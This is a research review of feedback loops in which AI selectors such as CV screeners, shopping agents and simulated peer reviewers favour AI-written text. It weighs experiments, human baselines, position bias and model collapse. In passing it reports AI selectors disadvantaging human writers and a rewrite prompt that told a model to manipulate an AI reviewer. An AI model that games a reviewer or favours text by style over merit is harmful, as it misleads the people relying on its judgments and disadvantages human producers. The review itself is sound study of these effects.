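# Feedback loops when AI selectors prefer AI-generated content

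## The loop and the claims it rests on

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a growing share of the world's text. They also increasingly select which CVs reach recruiters, which products shoppers see, and which web pages support an answer. If models tend to choose text that models wrote, people have a reason to let models write for them, and text overall may shift toward a machine style. How far this feedback loop goes and whether it displaces human work depend on a chain of separate claims.

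Suppose an accountant applies for a job with a CV she wrote herself. The employer receives more applications than its recruiters can read, so software screens them first. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes the usual stages. The software extracts structured information from the CV and the job description, turns both into numerical representations, and scores the match, either with a similarity measure or by asking an LLM for a recommendation. A recruiter then receives a ranked shortlist and makes the final decision. The accountant does not make the shortlist. She has heard that AI screens applications, so before her next one she asks a chatbot to improve her CV. The new version describes the same experience in different words, and this time she is shortlisted.

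It may have been luck, but Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, give some reason to suspect that the wording helped. In their simulations, candidates who used the same LLM as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. Her friends hear about it and do the same. At the next hiring round, more of the CVs are in the model's style, and anyone who still writes unaided competes against more of them. If the employer then tunes its software on the CVs shortlisted in earlier rounds, the software learns to look for that style, which completes the loop. Xu and colleagues warn that if such an advantage persisted over many hiring cycles, it could "lock in" the style of the dominant models, though they present this as a possibility, not a finding.

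Real applicants take the accountant's second step. *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests* (Jones, 2026) reports research by the jobs site CV-Library in which jobseekers changed their CVs because they believed an AI might read them.

An AI selector is an AI system that chooses or ranks items made by others, such as the screening software in this example. A producer is a person, firm or AI agent that offers an item for selection, in this case the accountant. The generator is the model that makes the content, in this case the chatbot. One model can be both selector and generator, but the loop does not require it. A selector's "preference" means a pattern in what it picks and implies nothing about an inner life.

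### Where AI systems already choose

Hiring has the best figures, though they vary widely. SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% of their organisations used AI in HR. Recruiting was the most common area of use, at 27%. Common uses there include screening CVs, writing job adverts and matching candidates to posts (SHRM, 2026). *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment, a figure from Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing tools. The surveys asked different people different questions, and SHRM's is probably the safer guide. Its 27% covers every use of AI in recruiting, so the share of organisations that let AI rank applicants can be no higher. However, 60% of very large organisations use AI in HR, compared with 33% of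 small ones, so the share of applicants who encounter AI may exceed the share of employers who use it.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes shopping assistants, which draw up a shortlist and leave the choice to the customer, from shopping agents, which pick the product and ask only for approval. Amazon's Rufus and ChatGPT's shopping research are assistants, while Meta's Muse can complete a purchase. The paper cites Adobe Analytics data showing that visits to US retail sites from generative AI tools were 693.4% higher in the 2025 holiday season than a year earlier, though from a modest base.

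Search engines increasingly answer questions themselves. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents and an LLM writes an answer from them, so retrieval largely determines which sources reach the reader. The use of LLMs in peer review is at an earlier stage. Xu and colleagues note that conferences and journals are beginning to experiment with LLM-assisted reviewing, while researchers use LLMs to improve the manuscripts under review. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that LLM-generated text already affects the criteria by which the field judges AI papers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI reviewers may come to favour papers that LLMs wrote. However, it extrapolates from an experiment on 200 short stories, half written by humans and half by machine, in which LLM judges strongly preferred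 the machine-written ones.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that the accountant's case illustrates can be set out as an argument:

1. AI selectors favour AI-made content beyond what its merit justifies.
2. Producers notice this and adapt, by using AI or by imitating its style.
3. The adapted content changes the pool from which selectors choose or from which models learn.
4. Opposing forces are too weak to stop the process.

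Therefore AI-made content displaces human-made content.

The phrase "beyond what its merit justifies" matters because AI-generated content is sometimes better. If a chatbot turns a muddled product description into a clear one, a selector that picks the clear one is doing its job. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate bias from merit by giving people the same choices. They found, for instance, that LLM selectors picked the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, while people picked it only 36% of the time. They treat the human rate, called the human baseline, as a plausible upper limit on what real differences in quality could explain. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model might respond to something useful that a hurried person misses.

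Producers can adapt only if they know or suspect what the selector rewards and can afford to supply it. Guo and colleagues note that retailers already edit their websites to improve their visibility in AI recommendations. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of AI writing help a "gate tax", which people pay to avoid discrimination and which falls hardest on those with least access to the best models. The advantage over people who write unaided disappears once every rival uses AI, but the choice of model can still matter. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* that when stronger and weaker candidates use different models to write their cover letters, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lose their place under the worst pairing of models, purely because of which model wrote for whom.

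The claim about opposing forces is the hardest to establish, because it concerns the net effect of many pressures, some of which push the same people in opposite directions. In November 2026, *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) reported that applicants were rewriting their applications to get past the software. Less than three weeks earlier, *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) had reported that young applicants were rewriting theirs for fear of sounding like AI. Their fear has some basis, since 82% of hiring managers in the Resume Genius survey were concerned about candidates' use of AI. Competition might also counteract the loop, because an employer whose software rejects good accountants for writing their own CVs loses them to a rival and so has a reason to repair or replace the software. Economists have long disputed this mechanism, as Laurito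 and colleagues note. Gary Becker's classic model implies that perfect competition erodes the effect of biased employers, while later models with market friction or less than fully rational actors allow the bias to persist.

It also matters whether the conclusion is about people's prose or people themselves. The accountant got the interview, so her own prose lost out, but she lost nothing except perhaps the price of a subscription. Laurito and colleagues treat this as their conservative scenario. In their speculative scenario, AI agents trade on their own account, using models that ordinary people cannot use, and gradually come to deal only with one another. People would then lose their place as sellers and partners. Evidence that AI selectors prefer AI prose is relevant to both scenarios, but the speculative one needs much more support.

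### Three kinds of loop

The third premise covers three mechanisms, which differ in what changes from one round to the next.

In the adaptation loop, the selector stays fixed and the producers change. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop over 20 rounds in six domains, including retail, books and news. In each round, an LLM ranks the documents that compete for a query. A statistical model then finds which of 25 measurable features, such as word count or citation density, best distinguish the top tenth. A second LLM rewrites a random subset of the other documents, about 29% of them on average, toward the five most distinguishing features, and the ranking starts again. The correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its independently judged quality fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, so a winning style became a poorer sign of quality. Rewriting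 toward randomly chosen features produced smaller changes in the three domains where Gao and colleagues tried it. The documents did not generally get worse, since average quality hardly moved in several domains and rose in retail. The simulation tracks movement toward whatever the ranker rewards, which is not necessarily movement toward AI authorship.

In the accumulation loop, the models stay the same while the pool fills with AI output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that publishers now put out as many AI-generated articles as human-written ones, and that a substantial share of the references LLMs cite are AI-generated. In its simulations, a search-enabled LLM retrieves pages it wrote from its earlier answers, so later answers build on earlier ones and become less diverse. The volume of AI text alone can drive this loop, but a preference for AI text would speed it up by making AI pages appear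 in the results more often than their share of the pool would predict.

In the retraining loop, a model itself changes because developers train it on what a selector chose. That model may be the selector or the generator. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*, retrained recommender systems, which act as selectors, on simulated clicks and found that the systems' preference for AI-made content grew as simulated users clicked on more of it. For generators, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on selected outputs raises the expected score under the selector's criterion while the variance of that score collapses. A toy case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a generator writes in an ornate style half the time, and a selector given two drafts keeps an ornate one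 whenever there is one. Three quarters of the kept drafts are ornate (1 − 0.5²). If developers retrain the generator to match the kept drafts after each round, that share rises to 94% in the next round and 99.6% in the one after. Real selectors follow a single criterion less strictly, and their criteria can change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes shift in response to the outputs they see, which then alters what they select.

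### How model collapse differs

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models that train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases at the tails of the original data, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies far less. The main cause is finite sampling. If a word makes up a fraction *p* of a text and the next model trains on *M* freshly generated words, the chance that the word is missing is (1 − *p*)^*M*. For a word that occurs once in 10,000 words and a sample of 10,000, that is about 37%, and if no older text remains, a lost word does not come back. Researchers dispute how much this threatens real systems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*,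 count eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and object that many prominent results assume developers delete all earlier data at every round. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that if data accumulates instead, collapse is avoidable under standard assumptions even as the proportion of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

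None of this requires a selector. Riis's *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) borrows the distinction between drift and selection from population genetics. Under drift, a rare form's expected share in the next round equals its current share. Its actual share rises or falls by chance, and the rarest forms are the most likely to disappear. Under selection, the expected share itself changes, as the ornate style's did. A larger sample weakens drift but doesn't change a selector's preference. Selection can also work against collapse. In Riis's model, publication rules that reward quality, correctness or novelty preserve structure that unfiltered reuse would erode. Human writers could therefore lose their audience to a selection loop even if the models don't degrade and the text stays readable.

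### Four senses of displacement

"Displacement" can mean a fall in human producers' share of the pool, their share of exposure, their income, or their absolute output. In this report, pool share is the AI-made fraction of all available items, and exposure share is the AI-made fraction of the items that selectors choose or rank at the top. Human work has the remainder of each. The four quantities often move together, but they don't have to. Imagine a market with 100 human-made and 100 AI-made articles, where a selector features ten a day, five of them human-made, and each featured article earns its maker $20.

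| Change | Human pool share | Human exposure share | Human income per day | Human output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | $100 | 100 |
| AI articles rise to 900; the selector still features five human ones | 10% | 50% | $100 | 100 |
| The selector adds 15 slots and fills them all with AI articles | 50% | 20% | $100 | 100 |
| The fee per article drops to $8 | 50% | 50% | $40 | 100 |
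| Human and AI output both halve | 50% | 50% | $100 | 50 |

Each change affects only one of the four measures. A count of AI articles on the web is therefore evidence about pool share, but it doesn't show what people read or what writers earn.

In the flooded market, where nine articles in ten are AI-made, the selector has to favour human work heavily to keep five of its ten slots for it. A neutral selector, equally likely to pick any given AI-made or human-made article (a selection advantage, *w*, of 1), would feature one human article a day on average. Human exposure would fall from 50% to 10% without any bias, because AI articles are cheap to produce, so displacement alone is not evidence for the first premise. A study of the job site Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert suggests that cheap writing can also hurt people in another way. As Pagan and colleagues summarise it, widespread AI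 use there stripped written applications of their value as a sign of ability, and clients hired high-ability workers 19% less often.

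## Do AI selectors prefer AI-written text?

AI-made items can fill a selector's list simply because they are cheap to produce, so a test for preference has to compare one AI-written text with one human-written text and hold everything else equal. The neatest way is to have a person and a model each describe the same item, such as a kettle, from the same facts. A selector that judged only the kettle would pick each description about half the time.

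AI selectors could still favor the AI version because it is better written, so the test also needs a baseline from people who don't know who wrote each version. Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which AI selectors choose AI-written text more often than people do.

### Products, abstracts and films

The experiments used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plot summaries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B wrote the AI versions. The same five models then served as selectors, so each judged its own texts and those of the other four.

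The human and AI texts shared their facts more closely in some tests than in others. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of features with no promotional prose, and the generator wrote a new description from that list and the product's title. For abstracts, the generator received the full paper without its abstract, along with a rough word limit, because otherwise its abstracts were two to three times as long as the originals. For films, it received only the title and year. The film texts were therefore matched least closely, since a model writing from memory may recount different events from those in the human summary.

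The selection prompts imitated a user asking an assistant to recommend one of two products, one of two papers for a literature review, or one of two films to buy. Each selector saw every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. It answered in free text, and a second query extracted its choice. The researchers excluded answers with no clear choice. For the human baseline, they hired 13 research assistants, six for each dataset, who chose between the same kinds of pairs and could also state no preference. The research assistants judged only pairs in which the AI-written text came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

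| Generator | Items | People chose the AI text | AI selectors chose the AI text | Gap in points | *w* for AI selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | 53 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4 | Abstracts | 61% | 78% | 17 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | 12 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | 37 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Abstracts | 49% | 60% | 11 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | −1 | 1.3 |

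The last column shows the selection advantage, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate at which the selectors chose the AI-written text. An AI selector was about eight times as likely to choose GPT-4's description of a product as the seller's own.

The 89% is an average across five models, all of which favored GPT-4's product descriptions. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the experiment's public records and confirmed that each model chose these descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The re-analysis detected no extra preference among the models for their own text, so they seem to share a general preference for AI-written text.

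AI selectors chose GPT-4's texts more often than GPT-3.5's in all three datasets. People did too, though for films the difference was a single point. The selectors' choices therefore depend at least partly on something people also notice. For products, however, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the rate at which people chose the AI-written text by 7 points and the rate at which AI selectors chose it by 23.

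### How much merit could explain

The evidence of bias is strongest for products. People leaned toward the seller's own description, while AI selectors strongly favored the AI-written one, so the selectors were responding to something these people didn't value.

The evidence from abstracts is less clear. People chose GPT-4's abstract 61% of the time, while the AI selectors chose it 78% of the time. GPT-4 may have written better abstracts than many scientists, which would explain part of the selectors' preference but not the 17-point gap between selectors and people. People and selectors chose GPT-3.5's film summaries about equally often, leaving no gap to explain.

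These gaps depend on a human baseline from only six judges. Each judge made many choices, but one person's choices tend to reflect one taste, so they are less informative than the same number of choices by different people. Suppose six judges share the work equally, and one who picks the AI text half the time is replaced by one who always picks it. The human rate would rise by about eight points, enough to remove most of the 12-point gap on films but little of the 53-point gap on products. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary and its findings not definitive, and they note that their judges were assistants, not actual users.

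Using people's choices as the baseline also means assuming that they are right wherever they disagree with AI selectors, but people have tastes of their own. If the judges found GPT-4's product descriptions gushing and marked the kettle down for it, part of the 53 points reflects a human dislike of the style rather than an error by the selectors. This hardly matters to a seller deciding whether to use a chatbot, because the AI selector picks the chatbot's version either way. It does matter for the claim that AI selectors favour AI text beyond its merit, because that claim needs a standard of merit that isn't just another judge's taste.

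The journal that published the study also printed a critical letter and a reply. The letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), points out that the selectors never saw an author's name and may have favoured surface regularities of style without recognising AI authorship. The original team's *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the results could be described this way, but argues that a selector which treats a style of prose as evidence of a better product is still reasoning badly, and that human sellers still lose sales. Both sides have a point. The harm is the same under either description, but if the selectors are responding to style, human writers could respond by learning that style.

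Yu also suspects that the human texts were less polished, especially any that amateurs or crowdworkers wrote, and suggests adding expert-written ones. Kulveit and colleagues reply that sellers often hire professional copywriters and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. The human judges provide better evidence than this general point about how such texts are usually written, because they read the actual descriptions and preferred the sellers' versions overall.

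The last objection in Yu's letter is that models learn to imitate effective communication, so their preferences may reflect efficiency and not prejudice. If so, the remedy might be to give more people access to AI writing help instead of correcting the selectors. Kulveit and colleagues respond that a text is effective only for some audience. If the audience is people, the study's human judges tested this, and their preferences differed from the models'. If the audience is other AI systems, "effective" just means that AI selectors choose the text, which is the finding Yu wanted to explain. This response works well for products but less well for abstracts, where people also preferred GPT-4's text.

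### Choosing by order

AI selectors also show position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, regardless of who wrote it. GPT-4 picked the first film listed 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did the same with products. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite bias with abstracts, picking the first one only 40% of the time.

Swapping the order of the texts keeps a bias towards the first item from favouring either author, but the bias still pulls the measured preference towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a selector that takes the first item 80% of the time regardless of content. In the other 20% of cases, it reads the texts and chooses the AI-written one 90% of the time. Because each text comes first in half the trials, the AI text wins 40% of all trials because of its position and another 18% because of its content. The experiment therefore records a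 58% preference for the AI text, although the selector chooses it 90% of the time when it reads the texts.

In general, if a selector decides a fraction *q* of cases by position and picks the AI text in a fraction *t* of the others, the recorded share is

*s* = *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *s* − ½ = (1 − *q*)(*t* − ½). Position bias multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − *q*, so it can hide a preference but can't reverse one. In the example, it reduces the selection advantage *w* from 9 to about 1.4.

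Żatuchin measured how common this is in the 27 runs whose records show which option came first. Depending on the run, the selector chose whichever text was in a particular position for 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Dropping those items changed the AI text's share by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42 at most. For instance, Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions over the sellers' 63% of the time in the raw data, but 83% among items where it made the same choice in both orders.

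Whether 83% is the truer figure depends on why the selector fell back on order. If it chose the first option without weighing the texts, the raw figure of 63% understates its preference. If it used order only to break ties, it has no preference on those items, and 63% is a fair summary of how much the wording matters. Laurito and colleagues say only that the true figure in their example "could be as high as 90%", which is consistent with both explanations. The human judges could declare a tie and the selectors could not, so the two columns of the table are not perfectly comparable. Still, position bias gives no reason to doubt the direction of the result, and any distortion of its size would make the preference look too small.

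A more serious problem is that some individual figures vary between runs. In three runs of one comparison, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while the number of unusable answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500. The published figure is 70%. The film results are weak evidence on their own, but the product results don't depend on any one such comparison.

### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

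A preference between two descriptions of a kettle might not carry over to longer, more demanding texts. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested scientific papers, starting with 100 that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, ten on each of ten topics. For each one, an AI agent built on DeepSeek models wrote a competing paper from the same keywords. A second agent then simulated peer review, with three reviewers, an author rebuttal, revised reviews and a chair's verdict. A revised version of the study used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro in turn as the model behind the reviews.

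The simulated reviewers were not arbitrary. On a separate set of 100 human submissions, the GPT-5.5 version predicted the conference's decision correctly 80% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.53 with those of human reviewers. All three versions favoured the AI-written papers:

| AI reviewer | Mean score, human / AI papers | Head-to-head wins, human / AI papers | Accepted, human / AI papers |
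|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 / 5.77 | 19% / 47% | 47% / 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 / 5.86 | 19% / 42% | 49% / 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 / 5.79 | 29% / 43% | 47% / 71% |

The two papers tied in the remaining head-to-head comparisons. The scores differ by a third of a point or less on a ten-point scale, but many papers score close to the acceptance threshold of 6, so small differences change many decisions.

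This comparison lacks the main strength of the product test, because the two papers in a pair share a topic but not an idea or a set of results. The AI papers' results were also fictional. Running real experiments would have cost too much, so the agent predicted what they would show. Li and colleagues capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matching human paper, so the AI papers couldn't win by claiming larger improvements. Their results could still be tidier than those of real research, where experiments fail and some findings don't fit the rest.

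Li and colleagues collected a partial human baseline. They picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer's scores most favoured the AI paper, by about 0.8 points on average. Thirteen people with graduate-level computer science training compared the papers without knowing who had written them, with two judging each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

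The 56.7% does not estimate how often people would disagree with the AI reviewer across all 100 pairs, because it covers only the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. Review scores are noisy, so those 15 will include many pairs in which chance raised the AI paper's score or lowered the human paper's. This would happen even with an unbiased reviewer, and people reading those papers afresh would often not see the difference. A random sample of pairs would have provided an estimate for all 100.

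The check is still useful despite this selection. If the AI reviewer's scores track quality even loosely, these are the pairs in which the AI paper was most likely to be better, yet people still didn't favour it. That is some evidence that the reviewer's preference for AI papers comes from something other than merit. The result is only weak evidence that people prefer the human papers. They favoured the human paper in 17 judgments and the AI paper in 10, with three ties, and a fair coin tossed 27 times gives a split at least that lopsided about one time in four.

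Another of their tests comes closer to holding the item fixed. An LLM polished human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the reported results. With 40% of a paper polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, almost to the threshold. No humans judged the polished versions, so better writing could account for some or all of the rise.

### Real reviews and lighter rewrites

Simulated reviewing may exaggerate an effect that matters little in practice. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for this effect in more than 125,000 real pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies which texts an LLM had helped to write. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored unassisted papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looks like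 favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

Most of that difference arose because AI-assisted reviews were lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. They made up 6.2% of the papers that a separate human reviewer rated 3 or lower, but only 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher. When Sharma and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers shrank to about 0.1 points, which could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.058). They found no reliable sign of it among accepted papers.

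Those reviewers were people who used an LLM and may have overruled it, so Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews on its own. In a sample of ICLR submissions, GPT-4o gave higher scores than the human reviewers did, and the gap was 0.63 points larger for AI-assisted papers than for others. Among accepted papers, this difference again disappeared. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, so its scores exceeded the human scores most for the weakest papers, whether or not they were AI-assisted.

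This kind of leniency is unlikely to explain the LLM-REVal simulation's result. It can narrow the gap between a weak paper and a stronger one, but it can't by itself put the weak paper ahead, and the AI papers in the simulation did come out ahead. The two studies also examined different kinds of paper. Sharma and colleagues counted a paper as AI-assisted if their method attributed more than 15% of its text to an LLM, while Li and colleagues' AI papers had no human author. Both results would be consistent with AI reviewers favouring wholly AI-written papers but being almost indifferent to papers that a chatbot had only touched up.

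A third design keeps a paper's findings and changes only the wording. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR submissions in several styles and gave the versions to six AI reviewers. One rewrite made the claims sound more certain and another hedged them. All six reviewers scored the hedged rewrite below the original, which they should not have done if they rewarded AI prose as such. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident rewrite above the original, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored it below, and the other two reviewers' scores did not differ significantly.

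Tone affected the decisions much more than authorship did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and done the reverse for only 2.8%. An AI writing tool could therefore help or hurt its user with an AI reviewer, depending on how confident it makes the user sound. However, the experiment is a weak test of AI authorship because the reviewers were mostly reading the original prose. About 80% of the sentences in the confident version and 72% in the hedged one were identical to the original. The originals may also have included some AI-assisted writing.

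Freer rewriting has produced a different result. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), LLM rewrites of 60 ICLR papers raised the scores that AI reviewers gave them. But some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, and one prompt told the model to try to manipulate the reviewer. Higher scores for such rewrites show that AI reviewers are easy to game, which is different from preferring AI prose.

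### Newer selectors

All five models in the original experiments came out before 2025, and few studies have directly repeated those experiments on later models. None of the peer-review studies combines newer selectors, matched content and a human baseline that covers more than a few extreme cases. Xu and colleagues' CV experiments, in which applicants gained from using the same model as the screener, concern a model's preference for its own writing rather than for AI-written text in general.

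*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a study by researchers at Columbia and Yale, comes closest to repeating the product test. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as shopping agents in a simulated marketplace and chose among eight products to meet a user's requirements. According to MediaCat UK's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds*, replacing a human-written description with an AI-written one raised the product's market share by 2.69% on average, though in most cases the share changed little.

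That is far from the 89% to 11% split in the earlier test, but a strong preference in a paired test may be compatible with a weak effect on sales. In the earlier test, both descriptions advertised the same product, so the selector could judge only the wording. A shopping agent comparing eight different products can also weigh the differences between them, and the wording may matter only when the choice is otherwise close. The studies also used different models as selectors, which could explain part of the drop.

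Literary writing offers a counterexample. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose the passage that better matched the named style. Without authorship labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and the AI models chose it 49.4% of the time, which is a slightly negative bias by Laurito and colleagues' definition.

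This human baseline is far larger than theirs, and the human text is by a celebrated author, which brings it closer to the expert writing that Yu asked for. AI selectors may favour AI prose over ordinary commercial copy but not over very good writing. However, the task was also different, matching a style rather than recommending a purchase, and some of the models may have known the book.

Labels strongly affected which passages the AI models chose. When Haverals and Martin told the models truthfully which passage was AI-generated, the models chose it only 29.8% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name, the rate rose to 64.1%. People's choices shifted in the same direction but by less, from 47.8% to 61.5%. An AI selector can therefore favor AI-written text when it is unlabeled but disfavor it when it is labeled as AI-generated.

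This matters because newer models have less need of a label to recognise AI text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, told human from AI prose with 55% accuracy, barely better than chance, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% on the same sample of 860 documents. The selectors that reliably chose GPT-4's product descriptions were of GPT-4o's generation or older, and probably reacted to the style without being able to identify its source. A current model often could identify it, at least when asked. If recognising AI prose affects selectors the way a label does, newer ones might turn against text that older ones favoured. If they can recognise it but don't take that into account when choosing a product, the old preference could persist.

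## Do models favour their own text or all AI text?

If AI models favour AI-written text in general, almost any capable chatbot will help the accountant in the opening example with almost any employer, and every applicant has a reason to move toward the same style. If each model favours its own text, she would benefit from finding out which model the employer uses and writing her CV with that one. A CV tuned for one screener would then do worse with another, and producers might divide according to which vendor's model they use.

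A model can favour both kinds of text, so the own-model premium is only its extra preference for its own text, beyond its preference for AI text in general. Showing that a model picks its own text over a person's doesn't establish this premium, because a general preference for AI text predicts the same choice.

### Separating the two preferences

Suppose models A and B each write product descriptions, and each then chooses between an AI-written description and the seller's own. They pick the AI version at these rates:

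| | A chooses | B chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A's text | 80% | 70% |
| B's text | 60% | 50% |

Both models pick A's text 20 points more often than B's, so A's apparent preference for itself is just a preference for A's writing that B shares. A also picks AI text 10 points more often than B does, whichever model wrote it. These two differences account for the whole table and leave no own-text premium. If B picked its own text 70% of the time instead of 50%, the own-text cells would average 75% and the other two 65%, a premium of 10 points.

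Żatuchin applied this reasoning to the results of Laurito and colleagues, whose five models served as both generators and selectors. The re-analysis models the rate at which a selector picks a generator's text over the human one as

share = average + generator effect + selector effect + own-model premium + noise.

The generator effect is how much selectors in general favour a given model's text. The selector effect is how readily a given selector picks AI text from any source. The premium applies only when the selector and the generator are the same model.

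Żatuchin tested whether a premium could be due to chance by shuffling the labels. Five selectors can be paired with five generators in 120 ways, only one of which pairs each model with itself. If models don't favour their own text, that pairing should look like any other. Across the three datasets combined, the premium was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), and 17 of the 120 pairings gave one at least as large (*p* = 0.14). By comparison, the five selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

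The premium was +0.013 for products, −0.010 for abstracts and +0.054 for films. The film figure looks like the best evidence of favouritism (*p* = 0.07), but the film results varied between pairs of models about seven times as much as chance in the individual choices would produce. A quirk in how one selector handles one generator's text affects hundreds of choices at once, so those choices provide much less evidence than the same number of independent choices would. The film figure would be highly significant if every choice were treated as independent.

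Position bias seems to have hidden a preference by Llama 3.1 for its own text. Overall, the model picked its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than it picked other models' descriptions. But it chose by position in 72% of the items with its own text, compared with 26% of the items with other models' text. Among the items it decided by content, it picked its own text 1.9 points more often. Counting only items decided by content also reduced Mixtral's apparent preference for its own descriptions from 12 points to 0.2.

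The design had a 97% chance of detecting a pooled premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points, but it can't rule out a premium of 3 points or less. It also can't show whether models favour text from other models by the same vendor, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two that shared one. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and acknowledges that the answer matters to its business. Others can check the calculations because they use the original team's public counts.

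### When a model's text repeats its beliefs

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a larger premium in a different kind of experiment. Models received a question with two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. Only one of the passages led to the right answer. On one set of questions where the Wikipedia passage led to the right answer, GPT-4 answered 18% correctly when it had written the other passage, although it answered all of them correctly when given only the Wikipedia passage.

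Their bias score is (*g* − *r*)/(*g* + *r*), where *g* and *r* are the shares of answers that match the generated and the retrieved passage. Applying Żatuchin's method to their table of four models gives a premium of +0.148, with *p* = 0.04, the lowest value possible for a table of this size. The score runs from −1 to 1, twice the width of a scale from 0 to 1, so the premium corresponds to about 7 percentage points in the share of choices, not 15.

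Even 7 points may not reflect a preference for the model's own prose. A model that writes a passage about a question usually includes the answer it would already give, so a preference for its own text is hard to separate from a preference for its own answer. Tan and colleagues argue that a model's existing answer is not a key factor, since models preferred generated passages even when these contradicted the answers they would have given unaided. That shows that the general preference for generated passages doesn't depend on agreement with the model's answer, but the extra preference for its own passages still might. Models also favoured passages from a sibling, such as the other Llama 2 model, almost as much as their own. The average bias score was 0.60 for a model's own passages, 0.56 for a sibling's and 0.39 for passages from the other model family. Siblings probably share many answers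 as well as a style.

The product test avoids this problem, because both descriptions draw on the same facts and the selector has no prior answer to defend.

### Screening CVs with the model that wrote them

The best-known evidence that models favour their own text comes from hiring. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 CVs that jobseekers had written before LLMs were in wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each CV and had nine models each write a replacement of 30 to 80 words based on the rest of the CV. Each model then compared its own summary with the jobseeker's, without the rest of the CV or a job description, and picked the stronger candidate.

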